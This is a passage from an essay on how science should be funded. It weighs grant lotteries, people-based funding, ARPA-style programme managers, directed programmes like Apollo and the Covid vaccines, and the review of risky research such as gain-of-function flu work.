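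This is evidence against golden tickets, and it suggests that average scores are informative even among rejected work. But a partial lottery would leave out the weakest of these papers, and a reviewer spending a real golden ticket may know something that is not reflected in the score. Wang also warns that an average cannot show whether the method achieves its purpose of finding rare breakthroughs.

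Evidence from actual grants is more favorable to lotteries. Extra money from an economic stimulus law let one NIH institute fund 165 projects that it would otherwise have rejected. These projects' citations per million dollars were not clearly different from those of 458 projects that had qualified for funding without the extra money.

### Funding people

A funder who can't predict which projects will succeed might do better by choosing researchers and letting them decide what to work on. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, appoints biomedical scientists for renewable seven-year terms and lets them change direction. Earlier terms lasted five years, and the institute usually renewed them at least once, even after a disappointing start. It also gave scientists it dropped some money while they looked for other support. A standard NIH grant pays for a particular project,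 and the money stops if reviewers do not renew it.

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared the two systems in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). They followed 73 Hughes investigators on the older five-year terms and 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied mostly on NIH grants, and adjusted for differences in their earlier records. The Hughes investigators published about 39% more papers, and nearly twice as many papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. They were also about a third more likely to publish papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier paper. Both results are what one would expect if the freedom to fail led people to take more risks.

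Wang calls this the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work, and it probably is. But the institute chose investigators it expected to do well, and its committees may have noticed promise that adjusting for past papers couldn't capture. It also gave them more money and prestige. The study can't show how much of the difference came from patience alone, or whether ordinary scientists would respond in the same way.

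The NIH has also long funded people, since it usually judges its in-house scientists on their recent accomplishments rather than their plans. Zheng et al. (2026), in *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants*, find that these scientists have more influence on clinical research per dollar, while grants to universities yield more papers and citations. This is weak evidence about the method of funding, because the in-house scientists work near a research hospital and differ from university researchers in other ways. But it does show that which method appears better can depend on the measure used.

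Another problem with choosing people by their records is that a good record may be partly luck. *Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018) simulated 1,000 careers and concluded that equal shares for everybody work better than large grants to the most successful. Each simulated person began with 10 units of capital, which represented success. A lucky event doubled this capital with a probability equal to the person's talent, usually between 0.4 and 0.8, while an unlucky event always halved it. Someone with a talent of 0.7 who met ten events of each kind could expect seven doublings and ten halvings, leaving an eighth of the original capital.

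The simulation assumes that luck is powerful, so it cannot be evidence that luck is powerful in science. Its measure of success is a bigger problem. Pluchino and colleagues counted how many talented people ended with more than 10 units, and their model does not include discoveries. When they shared a fixed sum equally, 98% of talented people passed that mark, compared with 45% when the money went to the most successful quarter. But equal shares gave everybody 10 units every five years, so most people would pass the mark just by collecting their grants.

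### Managers who can stop projects

The US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), founded in 1958, hires programme managers for a few years each and lets them choose projects, set targets and cancel work that falls behind. *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits DARPA with funding the early internet, GPS and surgical robots. Congress used the same design for ARPA-E, which funds energy research. ARPA-E's programme directors serve renewable three-year terms and do not have to follow reviewers' scores strictly. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the law requires them to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. They can also shrink a project or give it more money and time, according to Goldstein and Kearney's *Know when to fold 'em* (2020).

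This works only if somebody can tell early that a project is going badly. Suppose an agency has $100 million, and each project costs $1 million in its first year and $4 million to finish. One in ten would succeed if finished. Without reviews, the agency can fund 20 projects and expect two successes. Now suppose that a manager reviews each project after a year, keeps 80% of the future successes, and cancels 70% of the rest. The average cost of a project falls to

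1 + 4 × (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = $2.4 million

so the agency can start about 42 projects and expect 3.3 successes. If the manager might as well be tossing a coin, the agency can start 33 projects but expects only 1.7 successes, fewer than if it had left everyone alone.

Reviewing projects against targets suits research with a definite technical aim better than the study of how algae swim. In energy research, managers can check whether a battery holds its charge. But neural networks produced rather little of practical value for decades, and a manager who reviewed them in 1975 against a three-year target would probably have cancelled the work.

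Goldstein and Kearney later found that ARPA-E's directors tend to choose proposals on which reviewers disagree, with no significant loss in short-term performance. This is encouraging, though it doesn't show that these projects did better. The National Academies concluded that strong managers help create the conditions for success but do not ensure it.

### A fixed share for undirected work

Loeb, the Harvard astronomer, wants agencies to set aside a small fraction of their money, "say 20%", for centres where good scientists can work without specific goals. He objects to NASA asking applicants to list the milestones they expect to reach, because he thinks only people who take no risks can do so honestly. He accepts that most money should still go to projects with specific goals.

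A reserved share is useful because officials who judge one proposal at a time will tend to prefer those with predictable results. Each choice may be easy to defend, but together they can leave no money for less predictable projects. However, the 20% figure seems to be a round number rather than a calculated one. Reserving that share of the US health department's research budget would set aside about $9.7 billion, more than the NSF's whole research budget.

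Loeb's main evidence is Bell Labs, which he says produced the transistor, the solar cell and information theory by giving creative people freedom. The transistor is a poor example, since it came from a directed programme, and few firms could wait as long for results as AT&T did. The history suggests that freedom and a practical purpose can work well together in one laboratory, but it doesn't show how much an agency should spend on each.

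### What the argument leaves undecided

In 1945, Bush used the unpredictability of research to argue for $10 million a year. Scientists can use the same argument to defend the NSF's present $6.9 billion, or ten times as much. Because the argument doesn't determine how much to spend, a finance ministry has to estimate the marginal return, which is difficult.

The argument also gives no guidance on how to divide money between fields. A lottery would favor whichever field submitted the most proposals. If biologists submitted 600 proposals and physicists submitted 200, all equally expensive, biology would on average get three-quarters of the money. Physicists could raise their share to half by submitting 600 as well, without having any better ideas.

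Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed a way to choose between fields in *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963). He thought that specialists could judge whether a field was ready for progress and had able people in it, but that people outside the field had to judge whether it was worth pursuing. He proposed asking how much a field would contribute to neighbouring sciences, to technology and to society. He rated molecular biology very highly, and high-energy physics and human space flight much lower. His ratings are open to dispute, but they are specific enough to debate.

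The argument that anything might pay off doesn't help a funder choose between proposals, because it supports them all equally. It applies as much to a plan to study the healing power of magnets as to a plan to study proteins in algae. Someone who wants to fund only the algae study has to argue that it is more promising, perhaps because its method is sound or because its result would matter to other scientists. Even a lottery depends on this kind of judgment, since reviewers must decide which proposals may enter. Funders have to make these judgments, though the argument gives them good reason to be modest about them.

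### Telling bad luck from bad management

If a funder expects most projects to fail, taxpayers may wonder how they could tell if it was doing a bad job. Counting breakthroughs would take too long. Suppose that 1.5% of one agency's grants lead to a breakthrough, and 1% of another's. An auditor would need about 7,700 grants from each agency to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test, and perhaps several decades to learn how the grants turned out.

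Faherty (2026) argues in *New Science's Report on the NSF* that nobody can currently judge most proposed reforms of the NSF, because funders have run too few experiments and there is no widely accepted, rigorous measure of research quality. That seems right about final payoffs, but an auditor can look for several signs of bad management much sooner.

**Sound methods** are probably the most useful sign. An auditor can check whether studies were large enough to answer their questions and whether researchers reported the failures. Better still, the auditor can pay other laboratories to repeat a random sample of studies. If 80% of results hold up at one agency and 50% at another, repeating 40 studies from each would give about 32 successes at the first and 20 at the second, a difference that is unlikely to be luck. These checks catch careless work, but they don't show whether a sound study was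 worth doing.

**Variety of approaches.** For decades, much Alzheimer's research was based on the idea that clumps of a protein called amyloid cause the disease. Many drugs aimed at amyloid failed, and the recent ones that slow the disease do so only modestly. An auditor in 2005 could not have known how these drugs would turn out, but could have asked how much money was going to researchers who doubted the idea. Variety is easy to fake, though, because applicants can describe similar projects in different words, and it has no value if the alternatives are bad.

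If an agency says it takes risks but has never cancelled a project, its projects may be safer than it claims, or nobody may be checking them. A high cancellation rate is harder to interpret, because managers can cancel good projects too. It helps to know why each project ended and where the money went. Cancellation rates are of little use for judging long grants to individual researchers, because the purpose of those grants is to let researchers carry on after a failure.

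Managers can record their estimate of the chance that each project will reach its technical aim. If they give 100 independent projects a 10% chance each, they should expect about ten successes. The chance of three or fewer successes would be under 1%, so that result would suggest bad judgment rather than bad luck. This method works for aims that people can check within a few years, but not for eventual uses.

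It also helps to compare a risky programme with an ordinary one. Anna Goldstein told Physics Today that people who attack ARPA-E for taking risks with public money assume that risky projects do worse. She said it is important to test that assumption. A funder who cited the unpredictability of research to refuse every such comparison would be using the argument as an excuse.

### The case for directed research

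Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, thinks the defence of undirected research has done harm. In *Saving Science* (2016), he calls Bush's claim that progress comes from scientists freely following their curiosity a "beautiful lie". He credits much of America's technological success to the Defense Department, which wanted working technology and paid for whatever science it required. He argues that scientists who answer only to one another produce a lot of unreliable work. For example, researchers at the drug company Amgen tried to confirm the findings of 53 important papers and succeeded with only six.

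A portfolio protects a funder against honest failures, but a false result can also waste the time of everyone who builds on it, so the complaint about unreliable work is a serious one. Still, the Amgen papers were mostly about cancer and possible treatments for it, so a practical aim had not made them reliable. And the list of the Defense Department's successes, like Flexner's list, was compiled after the fact.

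Directed programmes have sometimes succeeded spectacularly. What people knew at the start seems to have made a large difference:

| Programme | What people already knew | What they still had to find out |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo, from 1961** | The laws of motion and gravity, and how to put a person into space | Whether crews could link two spacecraft, stay healthy for two weeks and land on firm ground |
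| **Covid-19 vaccines, 2020** | Which part of the virus to target, how to stabilise it, and how to get RNA into cells | Whether the vaccines were safe and protected people |
| **The American "war on cancer", from 1971** | That surgery, radiation and some drugs helped some patients | What makes a cell cancerous |

Apollo's engineers could list most of their open questions and design a test for each. The Gemini flights of 1965 and 1966 showed that astronauts could dock and could live in space for two weeks, and an unmanned probe landed safely on the moon in 1966. The programme cost about $25 billion and required a lot of invention, but it didn't depend on discovering a new law of physics.

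The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised less than a year after the virus's genetic sequence was published, but they drew on much older work. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported in 2005 how to alter RNA so that it did not provoke a harmful immune reaction, after funders had repeatedly turned Karikó down. By 2017, other researchers had learned to stabilise the key protein of a related virus. During the pandemic, the US government backed six main vaccines of three different types and paid to manufacture them before the trials had finished. It was funding a parallel search with a clear target and an easy way to recognise success, at a time when delay was enormously harmful.

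People who called for a war on cancer often compared it with Apollo. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, thought such a war was like trying to reach the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. The American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991, partly because of smoking. Some of the money spent on the war paid for basic research on how normal genes turn into cancer genes, and later drugs relied on that knowledge, but no manager in 1971 could have set a timetable for discovering it.

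Directed research is therefore a strong choice when people can name the remaining questions and test the answers. Sarewitz is right that many public problems get too little of it. The unpredictability of other research is not a reason to oppose a vaccine programme with a clear target.

### Research with foreseeable dangers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They hoped to learn which natural mutations to watch for. Other scientists feared that such a virus might escape and start a pandemic.

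The two sides disagreed about how likely that was. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic, with an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Fouchier replied that in a laboratory like his it would happen less than once in 33 billion years. An estimate that low depends on multiplying the effects of many safety measures, so it is badly wrong if several can fail together.

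The benefits of safe research are as hard to foresee as those of dangerous research, so unforeseen benefits, which defenders of dangerous research sometimes cite, are not a reason to choose it over safe research. Suppose a typical $1 million project brings $5 million in unforeseen benefits, and a dangerous project also has an expected harm of $3 million. The dangerous project looks worthwhile by itself, with a net gain of $1 million, but the same money spent on a safe project would gain $4 million. To match the safe project, the dangerous one needs at least $3 million in additional benefits that someone can identify in advance.

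The flu researchers did name some benefits, such as better warning of a pandemic, but people dispute whether these were large enough and whether safer experiments could have provided them. The US government stopped funding some work of this kind in 2014 and allowed it again in 2017 with a special review. Reviewers need to judge how an accident or misuse might happen, how bad it could be, and whether there is a safer way to learn the same thing, but they don't need to forecast every use of a discovery.

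Scientists have sometimes decided themselves that certain research should not be done. In December 2024 a group of 38 warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing organisms. Such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Some of the group had been working towards creating mirror cells and gave up that aim.

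Restraint of this kind depends on someone seeing the danger in time and on others agreeing to stop. A reviewer in 1938 could not reasonably have rejected Hahn and Strassmann's work on uranium on the grounds that it might lead to a bomb. Within a few months several physicists saw the danger, and Leo Szilard asked colleagues in other countries to keep their measurements secret, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway.
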